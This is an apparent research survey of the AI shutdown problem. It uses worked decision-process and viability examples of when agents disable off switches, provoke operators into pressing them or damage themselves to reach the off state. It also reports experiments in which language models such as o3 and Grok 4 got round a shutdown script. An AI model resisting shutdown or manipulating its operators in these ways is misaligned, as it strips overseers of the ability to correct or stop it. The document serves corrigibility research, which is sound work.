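# Counting shutdown as success: shutdown-seeking agents, safe off states and the risk of manipulating operators

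## Why the score given to being switched off matters

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when its operator tells it to, does not interfere with the operator's decision, and does useful work until then. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) posed it in *Corrigibility*, using a small mathematical model of an agent and a shutdown button. They did not expect engineers to fit such buttons to real machines on the basis of the model. They studied shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction, and because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid it, since it can achieve more of the goal by continuing to run.

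Simple programs pose no such difficulty. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no knowledge that people could turn it off and no means of stopping them. The difficulty starts with an agent that can foresee the press of the switch and can do something about it. (Talk of what such an agent knows or wants is shorthand. Thornley means only that it acts as though it knew or wanted something.)

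Some proposals change the score an agent receives for being off, but not its abilities. An agent that scores lower when it is off has a reason to resist shutdown. Counting shutdown as success removes that reason, but the agent may then gain by getting its operator to switch it off. The main dispute about these proposals is whether designers can remove the reason to resist without giving the agent a reason to influence its operator.

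### The coffee argument and a parallel case

The best-known version of the usual argument for expecting AI agents to resist shutdown comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose slogan for it is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In a 2016 article for Scientific American, he imagined a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has no built-in fear of death, but it cannot deliver the coffee once it is off, so it improves its chances by disabling its off switch, or even by killing anyone who might interfere.

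A machine can resist being switched off even if nobody builds in a survival instinct, contrary to a common reply to this argument, because staying on is a means to its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, points out that even a robot with no preference between life and death for their own sake must avoid death if death would keep it from its goal. Russell made the point more strongly in an online debate with Yann LeCun and others, quoted in the forum post *Fetch The Coffee!*. He described a toy model in which a human has some probability, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. He said the best plan for fetching coffee necessarily includes pressing that button.

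Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the coffee argument takes goals one at a time. A real agent may have several goals, and some, such as respect for what people want, can pull against staying on. He also doubts that experiments have yet supplied the missing support. In one he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models released in 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) got round the script in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. As in Russell's story, the resistance occurred when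 a task was unfinished. But a model that stops once its instructions are clear is not much like the coffee robot, which would resist even if clearly told to stop. The coffee argument is best read as a claim about what follows if an agent cares about only one thing and being off prevents it.

An agent can have a reason to guard its off switch even if it has no task to complete. Suppose a machine is required only to keep its own condition within bounds, such as keeping its battery above a fifth of capacity and its control software running. When the operator turns it off, the software stops, so the machine is out of bounds and can do nothing afterwards to get back. If its designer counts every moment out of bounds as a breach, the machine has as much reason to guard its switch as the coffee robot has.

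### A worked example

The usual model for such cases is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses it to describe a set of small test environments for learning agents. An MDP consists of states, a starting state, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

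Suppose an assistant completes one job per timestep and earns a reward of 1 for each. At every timestep, there is a 10% chance that its operator presses a switch that puts it in the off state. This state is absorbing, meaning that the assistant never leaves it. While it is on, the assistant has three options.

- It can work and leave the switch alone.
- It can spend one step disabling the switch. It earns nothing in that step, and the operator may still press in time, but from then on the switch is dead and the assistant works forever.
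- It can spend a step provoking the operator, by spoiling a job for instance. It earns nothing, and the chance of a press in that step rises to 50%.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its face value, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. A reward of 1 at every step forever is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The assistant never leaves the off state, so if the designer gives that state a reward of r per step, being off is worth 10r.

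Now let being off earn nothing. If V is the worth of working and leaving the switch alone, then V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 0), so V is about 5.3. Disabling the switch first is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, which is better even though it costs the assistant a job. Repeating the sums for other scores gives this:

| Reward per step while off | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch, then work | Provoke until the operator presses |
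|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | **8.1** | 0 |
| 1 | **10** | 9 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 9.9 | **16.4** |

The assistant has the same abilities and the same operator in every row. Only the score for the off state differs, and this changes the best plan from disabling the switch, to ignoring it, to goading the operator into using it.

Russell's "however small" holds if the agent loses nothing by interfering, but in this example interfering uses a step the assistant could have spent working. If being off earns nothing and the chance of a press is below about 1.4% per step, the assistant does better to leave the switch alone. This gives little protection, because the threshold falls to about 0.01% if the assistant is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9. Thornley proves a related general result, that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the switch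 later.

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises reward but must choose among plans whose expected cost, which the designer counts separately, stays within a budget. The designer can define a constraint set, the states in which the agent may be, and assign a cost of 1 to each step spent outside it. Suppose the off state lies outside the set, costs carry the same discount of 0.9, and the budget is 1. Being off then has a total cost of 10. If the assistant always leaves the switch alone, its expected cost is about 4.7, which is over budget. If it disables the switch at once, the expected cost is 0.9, because the switch can be pressed only during that first step. The assistant therefore has to tamper with the switch, however large the reward for being off, because reward cannot offset a cost that exceeds the budget. If the designer puts the off state inside the constraint set instead, being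 off has no cost, and what the assistant does about the switch depends only on the rewards.

### Failure, success or neither

Designers rarely choose to score the off state as failure, but ordinary designs often do so by default. An agent that earns reward by working and nothing after shutdown falls in the top row of the table. An agent with a constraint on its own condition is in a similar position if nobody thought to list "off" among the permitted states. Leike and colleagues note that a return of zero for being off is almost never neutral. The agent is indifferent to shutdown only if it expects a return of exactly zero from staying on. If it expects a positive return, it gains by preventing shutdown, and if it expects a negative one, it gains by turning itself off.

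Designs that score the off state as success differ in how strongly they favour shutdown. The mildest puts the off state in the constraint set, so the agent can meet its requirements by being off as well as by running properly. This makes shutdown acceptable without making it a goal, although if running always risks a breach, off may be the only state in which the agent can never fail. A stronger version puts the off state in the target set, the states the agent is meant to reach, or rewards the agent more for being off than for working. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) goes furthest, proposing agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, with barriers that make useful work the easiest way to achieve it.

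A third group of designs is meant to make the agent neutral about being switched off, as in the middle row. In the example, this required a reward of exactly 1 per step for being off, the same as the assistant earns by working, and that reward would have to change whenever the work became more or less rewarding. Soares and colleagues therefore examine utility indifference, which adds a compensating term to the agent's utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the operator presses the shutdown button. Another proposal, which builds on Thornley's work, is to train agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Researchers working on safe interruptibility look for learning rules that keep an agent from learning to seek or avoid interruptions.

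An agent can also be given a reason to accept shutdown without changing the score of the off state. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of zero, or announce its plan and let a human decide. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is unsure whether the plan would. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to the plan being worth 1 to her and a 40% chance to it being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. Letting her decide is worth 0.6 if she judges correctly, because she stops the plan exactly when it is bad. The robot therefore keeps its off switch working and has no reason to switch itself off. This result depends on the human's judgement and the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain of the plan's value gains nothing by asking, and if the human might judge wrongly, it does better to decide for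 itself.

### Why the agent must not cause the press

Thornley reduces the shutdown problem to three requirements. The agent should

1. shut down when the operator presses the shutdown button;
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

Thornley credits the problem to Soares and colleagues, whose own list has five requirements, including that any new agents the agent builds also obey shutdown commands. Thornley's third requirement is needed because a machine that never does anything would meet the other two. He also worries that if safe agents are useless, developers may build useful ones that nobody can turn off.

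The second requirement includes the words "or cause" because operators press the switch when an agent behaves badly. If an agent gains by being off and cannot reach the switch itself, bad behaviour is the obvious way to get switched off. Soares and colleagues conclude that if the utility of shutdown is high enough, the agent may do deliberate harm to convince its programmers to press the button. In the bottom row of the table the assistant only spoils some jobs, but nothing in the model limits it to that. The model contains only the chance of a press, and a threat or sabotage would presumably raise that chance more than a spoiled job does.

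Thornley's first theorem states that, under conditions he lists, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed will try to cause the pressing. In his simplest setting, the agent loses nothing by manipulating. When manipulation does reduce its reward, a range of off-state scores can leave the agent with no reason to manipulate. In the running example, the assistant leaves the switch alone for any off-state reward between about 0.74 and 1.53 per step, so a designer could score being off as somewhat better than working and still get an assistant that works. The width of this range depends on how much reward the assistant loses by interfering. If it lost nothing by either disabling the switch or provoking the operator, the range would shrink to the single value 1. Soares and colleagues observe that in their own model, too, the score must be closer to the exact balance when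 the agent loses less by manipulating. A design that scores shutdown as success thus relies on its designer's estimate of the least reward an agent must give up to provoke an operator, and a more capable agent is likely to find ways that sacrifice less than the designer expected.

Thorstad's version of the problem drops the requirement that an agent not try to cause its own shutdown, because he thinks an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage it. That seems right for an agent that discovers a fault in itself and reports it, and Soares and colleagues also accept that some actions that make operators more likely to press the shutdown button are not manipulative. But his reasoning does not cover an agent that creates the fault. A reward for being off cannot distinguish the two cases, because an honest report and a staged emergency both end in the off state and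 earn the same score there.

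## Treating the off state as safe in a constrained decision process

Suppose a designer requires only that a machine keep its condition within bounds, and let K stand for the constraint set. The designer must then decide what becomes of the demand when the operator switches the machine off. It can take three forms:

- Off forbidden: the machine must stay in K forever, and the off state is not in K.
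- Off allowed: the machine must stay in K forever or until it is off.
- Off required: the machine must stay in K until it is off, and it must eventually be off.

Allowing the off state without requiring it does not by itself give the machine a reason to prevent shutdown, as forbidding it would, or to seek shutdown, as requiring it would. However, a tight limit on the cost the machine may accumulate while running can still give it a reason to seek shutdown.

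### Which states can meet each demand

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within limits, represents each demand as a set of states. If off is forbidden, the relevant set is the viability kernel of K, which *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines as the set of starting states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in K forever. A state can be in K but outside the kernel because, as *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) points out, a system may be able to avoid failure at the next step and yet be certain to fail later. For example, a car sliding on ice towards a wall is still undamaged, but no action can prevent the crash.

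If off is required, the relevant set is the capture basin of the off state within K, meaning the states from which the system can reach off without leaving K first. Control engineers speak of a reach-avoid problem, in which a system must reach a target set and avoid an unsafe set until it gets there. *Reach-avoid Verification Based on Convex Optimization* (2022) equates the solution set of that problem with the capture basin, and its definition also covers versions with a time limit. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) makes the same contrast for systems that involve chance. A designer may want to maximise the probability that the system never leaves its safe set, or the probability that it reaches its goal without leaving the safe set first.

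An agent that is allowed, but not required, to be off needs a separate set, consisting of the states from which it can stay in K forever or until it is off. Because the off state is absorbing, the designer can get this set by adding off to K and taking the ordinary viability kernel. The term "viability kernel with a target" can mislead here, because *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies* (2025) uses it for the capture basin, where the system has to be in the target at a fixed final time.

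That addition can make many other states acceptable. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* gives the general rule that if a system can stay in its target forever, and the target lies within the constraint set, then every state in the capture basin is also viable. The rule applies here because a switched-off agent stays off, so the agent can meet its constraint from any state where it can safely get itself switched off.

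The same idea exists for systems that move continuously. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* presents a theorem that Nagumo proved in 1942. Under mild conditions, a system can stay in K for at least some time from every state in K exactly when its direction of motion never points out of K. If the system only has to stay in K until it reaches a closed target in K, this condition needs to hold only outside the target.

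For a model with finitely many states, a short loop finds all these sets. Let Pre(X) be the states in which the agent has an action that is sure to lead into X, whatever the operator does and however chance falls. To find the viability kernel, start with V₀ = K and repeat

Vₖ = K ∩ Pre(Vₖ₋₁).

*Underapproximation of Reach-Avoid Sets for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Lagrangian Methods* (2017) gives a recursion of this form. Vₖ contains the states from which the agent can stay in K for k more steps. These sets can only shrink as k grows, and as *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) notes, once they stop changing they equal the kernel. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* applies the recursion to state-action pairs. It removes each pair that leads outside the surviving states, then each state with no pairs left, and repeats. The result lists the safe states and the actions the agent may take in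 each.

If off is required, the loop starts from the target and grows. Let W₀ contain only the off state, and repeat

Wₖ = {off} ∪ (K ∩ Pre(Wₖ₋₁)).

Wₖ contains the states from which the agent can guarantee that it will be off within k steps. If off is allowed, the formula is the same, but the loop starts from K together with off and removes states instead of adding them. A fixed point is a set that the formula leaves unchanged. Growing from off gives the smallest fixed point, and trimming gives the largest. The largest also includes the states from which the agent can run safely forever but cannot guarantee that it will end up off.

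### A machine with a damaged state

As an illustration, take a battery-powered machine with four states. In state A it is healthy. In state B its battery is damaged and will catch fire at the next step if the machine carries on. The other two states are harm, in which the battery burns, and off. The constraint set K consists of A and B. In B the machine can carry on, which leads to harm, or trip a cut-out that works only when there is a fault, which leads to off. In A it can

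- work, which keeps it in A unless the operator presses the switch;
- block the switch for that step and work, which is sure to keep it in A;
- overload the battery, which leads to B, or to off if the operator presses first.

An action is admissible in A if a machine that takes it every time it is in A, and acts well in B, is sure to meet its demand. The loops give these results:

| Demand | States that can meet it | Admissible actions in A |
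|---|---|---|
| Off forbidden | A | block |
| Off allowed | A, B, off | work, block, overload |
| Off required, and the operator may never press | A, B, off | overload |

If off is forbidden, both ways out of B leave K, so the first round deletes B. In A, working may end in off, and overloading leads to B or off. Only blocking is certain to keep the machine in A, so a machine that obeys its constraint has to tamper with its switch. In B, the constraint also gives the machine no reason to prefer shutdown to fire, because both breach it.

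If off is allowed, the loop deletes nothing. In A the machine may block its switch but no longer has to, and in B it must trip the cut-out, as a sensible designer would want. But it may also overload its own battery, because it can always switch off before the fire. The need to survive was the machine's only reason to avoid damaging itself, so if the machine is expensive or its work matters, the reward now has to discourage such damage.

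If the machine is required to reach the off state, the loop adds B in the first round, because the cut-out is certain to work. It adds A in the second, because overloading leads to B or off. Working does not qualify, since the operator may never switch the machine off. A healthy machine can therefore be sure of turning off only by damaging itself.

This last result depends on treating the operator as completely unpredictable. If the operator has a 10% chance of pressing the switch at every step, a machine that just does its work will eventually be off with probability 1, and it fails the demand only if it permanently blocks the switch. The problem returns if there is a deadline. After ten steps of ordinary work, the chance that the operator has pressed the switch is only 65%, so a designer who demands a 95% chance of being off by then is requiring the machine to make shutdown more likely.

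### A budget for running costs

These sets do not include the value of each choice, so unlike a constrained MDP, they cannot show whether the machine will block its switch when it is free to do so. In another illustrative example, the agent again earns a reward of 1 for each step of work and nothing while off, the operator presses the switch with probability 0.1 at each step of work, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each step of work now also adds 0.2 to a separate cost, which might represent a small risk to bystanders. The agent can block the switch permanently, which subtracts k from its reward once. Blocking takes effect immediately and, unlike disabling the switch in the earlier example, does not use up a step.

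If the agent leaves the switch alone, its discounted working time and its reward are both 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26. Its discounted time off is the remainder, 10 − 5.26 = 4.74. If it blocks the switch at once and works forever, it earns 10 − k and incurs a cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2.

| Cost per step while off | Budget | Cost of leaving the switch alone | Cost of blocking at once and working forever | Which of these plans fits the budget |
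|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.79 | 2 | only blocking |
| 0 | 2 | 1.05 | 2 | both |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 2 | only leaving the switch alone |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 2 | neither |

In the top row, each step spent off has a cost of 1, and even a short delay in blocking the switch puts the expected cost over the limit. If the agent works for one step and then blocks, the operator may already have pressed the switch, and the expected cost is 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10) = 2.72. As in the earlier constrained example, the agent has to tamper with its switch at once, whatever the value of k.

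If being off has zero cost, the same budget of 2 no longer restricts the agent. It compares 10 − k with 5.26 and blocks if k is below about 4.74. Treating the off state as safe means the constraint no longer forces the agent to tamper, but the reward still gives it an incentive to. The agent can also stay within the budget without touching the switch when being off has a positive cost, as long as that cost is no more than 0.2 per step, the same as working.

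A tighter budget can still leave the agent with a reason to block the operator's switch. With a budget of 1.2, the agent cannot work forever, and its discounted working time can be at most 6. Leaving the switch alone gives only 5.26, because the operator tends to press it before the agent has spent its budget. If the agent can also switch itself off, it can block the operator's switch and decide when to shut down instead of leaving that decision to the operator. Stopping after eight steps gives a working time of 5.70, and stopping after nine would exceed the budget. If it stops after nine steps with probability 0.71 and after eight otherwise, the expected cost is exactly 1.2 and the agent earns 6 − k, which is more than 5.26 if k is below about 0.74.

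Other plans need less blocking. The budget limits only the expected cost, so the agent can choose at random once, at the start, blocking the switch and working forever with probability 0.156 and otherwise leaving the switch alone. This plan earns 6 − 0.156k on average, which is more than never blocking earns when k is below 4.74. A plan without randomness does almost as well. The agent leaves the switch alone for nine steps and, if it is still running, blocks the switch and works forever. The expected cost is 1.195 and the expected reward is about 5.97 − 0.15k. Tests lasting only nine steps would not reveal this second plan.

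Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems*, prove that a single random choice can make a large difference to a constrained agent. In one version of their smallest example, an agent can stay where it is, safely and forever, or keep trying for a goal. If it keeps trying, it eventually either reaches the goal or fails, with a 50% chance of each, but the designer permits only a 25% chance of failure. An agent that follows one fixed rule at every step can never try, because a rule that gives trying any chance at all eventually leads to the same 50% chance of failure. An agent that tosses a coin once, and then either keeps trying or stays put for good, fails 25% of the time and reaches the goal 25% of the time. So a designer who checks only the best fixed rule can overlook plans that obey the same constraint and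 score higher, including plans that block the off switch in only some runs.

With a budget of 0.8, the agent can work for a discounted time of at most 4. If it just works and waits for the operator, it exceeds the budget, so it has to stop sooner. If it can switch itself off or idle at zero cost, it can meet the budget without involving the operator. If it can do neither, it must make the operator press sooner. Provoking the operator at every step, with the 50% chance of a press assumed earlier, would reduce the expected cost to 0.36. The agent then has to bring about its own shutdown through the operator, even though the designer gave no reward for being off and only assigned it zero cost.

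Discounting makes all these budgets look safer than they are. At a discount factor of 0.9, a breach that starts at step 50 and never ends adds only 0.05 to the discounted total. Omidi and colleagues find a related error in a simulated pendulum that must stay near upright. They compare the set of states from which the pendulum can stay within its limits forever, with probability 1, to a discounted approximation of that set. At discount factors between about 0.97 and 0.99 per step, the approximation also includes states from which the pendulum has some chance of leaving its limits under every policy. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) argue in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that designers cannot discount the probability of failure the way they discount other rewards. But removing discounting makes the agent's obligation to block shutdown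 harder to avoid, because if off counts as failure, an agent that leaves its switch alone is certain to fail in the long run.

### How safe-learning research scores the end of a run

Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error under a safety constraint. Most of this work concerns crashes and falls, and the papers below do not model an operator who can switch the agent off. But anyone who applies their methods to a machine with an off switch must decide whether the off state counts as safe, and the methods differ in how they treat the end of an episode.

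Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, count every termination as a failure. In their model, a robot that leaves its safe set enters a single termination state, whatever the kind of failure, and stays there. Safety is the probability of not having reached that state. For most systems this probability falls towards zero over time, so they measure the long-run factor by which it shrinks per step, and a policy with a factor closer to 1 counts as safer. This makes sense for the robot arm they tested on food preparation, where leaving the safe set is always bad. But suppose an engineer also recorded an operator's presses of the switch as terminations. In the example above, an agent that leaves its switch alone would have a factor of 0.9 and one that blocks it would have a factor of 1, so the measure would rank the second agent as safer.

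A shield makes the same labelling error more serious, because it restricts what the agent can do. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) builds a shield for models in which every state is labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The method computes, for each state, the smallest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. These probabilities are again a smallest fixed point, in which an unsafe state has the value 1 and any other state has the lowest average value of its successors that some action can secure. The shield then permits only behaviour that keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a chosen limit. If the designer labels off as unsafe and sets the limit at zero, the shield in the example permits only blocking, and it would stop an agent that tried to leave the switch alone. If the designer labels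 off as safe, the shield permits both behaviours.

The calculation can also mislead if it stops too early. Suppose off is labelled "unsafe" and the agent cannot block its switch. The computed chance of ending up off is 0.1 after one round, 0.19 after two and 0.27 after three, but the true value is 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that stopping early gives only a lower bound, and they use algorithms that give an upper bound instead.

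Lee and colleagues distinguish good endings from bad ones. In their example, a goal state and a failure state both end the run, but only failure counts against the constraint. Each move earns −1, so the agent scores better when the run ends sooner. It starts next to the failure state and two moves from the goal, and can head for either. Suppose a move from the starting position goes the intended way 70% of the time. Heading for failure then ends the run after about 1.6 moves on average and leads to failure 89% of the time, while heading for the goal takes about 3.3 moves and leads to failure 59% of the time. Heading for failure therefore earns more reward, and only a limit on the chance of failure, which Lee and colleagues set at 85%, rules it out. If being off counts as a good ending in such a design, the constraint doesn't penalise it, so the sign of the reward per move determines whether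 the agent has a reason to be off or to stay on. At −1 per move, it has no reason to block its switch but does have a reason to be off soon. If each move earned +1 instead and being off earned nothing, it would have a reason to stay on.

The example also shows that an agent can have trouble learning to respect such a limit. A simple learner that currently heads for the goal estimates the risk of a single move towards failure, assuming it will behave well afterwards. This estimate, 82%, is within the limit, so the learner switches to heading for failure. The risk of doing so every time is 89%, which exceeds the limit, so it switches back, and it alternates forever. Lee and colleagues had to change the algorithm to stop this alternation. A designer who relies on the constraint to separate acceptable shutdowns from bad endings needs a learner that can settle on a policy within the limit.

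Omidi and colleagues allow an ending that is neither a goal nor a failure. They give the agent a reward of 1 for each step in the goal set and a separate score of 1 for each step outside the set it must avoid. The agent can't leave either set once it enters, so its long-run average reward equals the probability that it ever reaches the goal, and the average of the separate score equals the probability that it never fails. A designer can forbid the off state by putting it in the avoid set, make it a goal by putting it in the goal set, or allow it by putting it in neither. If the off state is in the avoid set, even requiring just a 1% probability of never failing forces the agent in the example to block its switch in at least 1% of runs.

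Their simulated ship tries to reach a port on a river while the wind pushes it towards an island and the banks. In one patch of shallow water it can drop anchor and stay for good, a neutral ending that earns nothing and breaks no rule. If the designer demands a 95% chance of never hitting anything, the best policy ends with the ship at anchor in 87% of runs and in port in only 8%. If the required chance is 85%, the ship ends at anchor in 45% of runs and in port in 40%. At 65%, it never anchors permanently, and it reaches port in 67% of runs and hits the island or a bank in the other 33%.

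An off state can count as safe in a constrained decision process if stopping there harms nobody. A strict enough safety constraint can then make shutdown the usual outcome even when nothing rewards it, because every further attempt at the task carries some risk. An agent that can switch itself off would do so and get less work done. If only the operator can switch it off, the agent depends on the operator's decision to reach safety, and a stricter constraint gives it more reason to influence that decision. Designers can avoid this by giving the agent a safe way to wait while it stays on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) notes that the safest policy is often to stay in the current position, and describes this as a drawback because an agent that never moves earns little. The same behaviour is useful in an agent with an off switch,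 because if it can wait safely, it does not need its operator to shut it down.

In Wachi and Sui's own method, a sensible safety rule can exclude shutdown by accident. They study agents such as a Mars rover that cannot tell in advance which ground is safe. The rover starts with a set of states known to be safe and certifies a new state only if it can reach that state and return safely to one it has already certified. The test for returning uses a growing loop like the one for requiring off, with the certified states as the target. An agent cannot leave an absorbing off state by its own actions, so the rover can never certify off, however harmless it is, unless the designer includes it in the initial set. But including off also relaxes the rule for other states, because reaching off now counts as returning. The rover may now enter a state like B in the battery example, where the only safe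 way out is to switch itself off, and the designer could lose a working rover without any breach of the safety constraint.

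## How the reward scale makes an agent seek or avoid its own end

An off state that earns nothing can be the best or worst possible outcome for an agent, depending on the rewards it gets while it is on. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000.

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and adjusts the weights as percepts arrive. It chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No real computer could do the full calculation, and Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently.

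### Death as missing probability

Some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI therefore has to consider environments in which the probabilities of the next percept sum to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure. For example, if an environment gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other percept 0.3, then 0.1 is missing.

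Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies. AIXI is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has nothing to work on and the agent never acts again, which is what shutdown means here. For an environment μ, a history h and an action a, the probability of death is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ μ(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e.

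Their other definition treats death as an absorbing state in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. Under this definition the probabilities sum to 1, but somebody has to choose the reward that comes with that percept.

Their Theorem 5 shows that the two definitions are equivalent if that reward is 0. Any environment with missing probability can be given a "death" percept that has exactly the missing probability and repeats forever once it occurs. The value of a policy is a sum of discounted rewards, each multiplied by its probability. The death percept adds only zeros to this sum, so every policy has the same value in both environments, and an agent that maximises value acts the same way in both. In the original environment, the agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although no one specified that reward.

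### When being off is better than staying on

The next two theorems concern an agent that knows its environment. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of 0, because no rewards follow it. Martin and colleagues assume that the agent always has at least one action whose value is not 0.

- Theorem 7: if no reward is negative, that other action must have a positive value. The agent prefers it and avoids certain death.
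- Theorem 8: if all rewards are negative, every action that does not lead to certain death has a negative value. The agent prefers 0 and takes a deadly action if there is one.

Moving the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns the first agent into the second. Martin and colleagues describe this as a change under positive linear transformations, which multiply by a positive number and add a constant. Only the constant matters, because it changes the value of staying on but not the value of death. Multiplying every reward by 5 multiplies every value by 5 and leaves death at 0, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect of the constant as a tripwire.

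The same comparison works for any agent with an absorbing off state. If being off earns r_off per step and the discount factor is γ, the agent prefers to be off now when

r_off / (1 − γ) > V,

where V is the value of the best plan that keeps it on for at least one more step. With γ = 0.9, the results for an agent that either runs forever or switches off at once are:

| Change to the rewards | Reward per step while on | Reward per step while off | Value of running forever | Value of being off | Agent prefers |
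|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | on |
| Multiply all by 5 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | on |
| Subtract 2 while on | −1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | off |
| Subtract 2 while on and while off | −1 | −2 | −10 | −20 | on |

The last row shows that a shift is harmless if it also applies to the off state. A designer who changes the working rewards but forgets the off state gets the result in the third row.

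Whether an agent stays on depends on the value of its whole plan, not just the sign of the next reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that loses 1 per step for three steps and then earns 1 per step forever has V = −2.71 + 7.29 = 4.58, so it stays on through the losses. If it earns 1 per step for three steps and would then lose 1 per step forever, its best plan is to collect the 2.71 and then switch off.

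When an agent's survival is uncertain, adding a positive constant to every reward favours actions that keep it running longer. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding a constant changes the agent's average discounted reward by exactly that constant times the probability of survival. In the earlier budget example, an assistant that leaves its switch alone has a discounted working time of 5.26, and one that blocks the switch has 10. Each extra unit of reward per working step therefore increases the advantage of blocking by 4.74, even if the designer added it only to make the numbers positive.

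An agent can gamble with its survival even when all its rewards are positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action that earns 1 and a risky one that earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the run before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If the designer subtracts 0.75 from both rewards, they become 0.25 and 1.25, which are still positive. But playing safe is now worth 0.25 and taking the risk is worth about 0.42, so the agent gambles. This is consistent with Theorem 7, which rules out only certain death.

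Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that missing probability has to mean death. A program that stops making predictions may simply be a poor model of a world that carries on, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance, and study an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation. If the lowest reward is 0, the worst continuation is 0 forever, which has the same value as death. But in their example the lowest reward is 1. Assuming a reward of at least 1 per step raises the value of always taking the risk to 4/3, which is higher than the value of playing safe.

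Adding a constant to every reward no longer changes the behaviour of this pessimistic agent, because the lowest reward moves with all the others. Negative rewards give it no reason to seek missing probability either, since it expects the missing probability to bring the lowest reward forever. The reward-shift result therefore depends on reading the missing probability as death, although Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. A designer whose machine has a real off switch can avoid this dispute by putting the off state in the model explicitly and choosing its reward.

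### What a surviving agent learns about shutdown

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is without ever observing its own death. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a "normalised" version, which scales the risky environment's probabilities up to sum to 1 so that death never happens. Each time the agent survives a step, the weight of the risky version relative to the normalised one is multiplied by the survival probability that the risky version gave for that step. This ratio can therefore fall but never rise (Theorem 10).

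Suppose an assistant initially gives equal probability to two possibilities: its operator has a 10% chance of pressing the switch at each step, or the operator never presses it. After surviving ten steps, the assistant gives the first possibility a probability of 26%, and after fifty steps, 0.5%. A warning from the operator would not help, because, given survival, it is equally likely under both possibilities. Theorem 11 states that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, goes to zero in the long run even if the environment is risky. With a steady 10% risk, hardly any agent survives that long, but the survivors' beliefs are badly wrong well before then.

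Surviving without being shut down can make an agent less inclined to tamper with its switch. In the first example of the assistant, being off earns no reward and disabling the switch takes one step of work. The assistant with even odds would disable the switch at once. If it can't reach the switch until it has survived ten steps, it leaves the switch alone, because shutdown now seems too unlikely to justify losing a step of work. The agent has only stopped expecting shutdown, and the operator is as likely to press the switch as before, so a designer who saw this in a test might wrongly conclude that the agent accepts shutdown.

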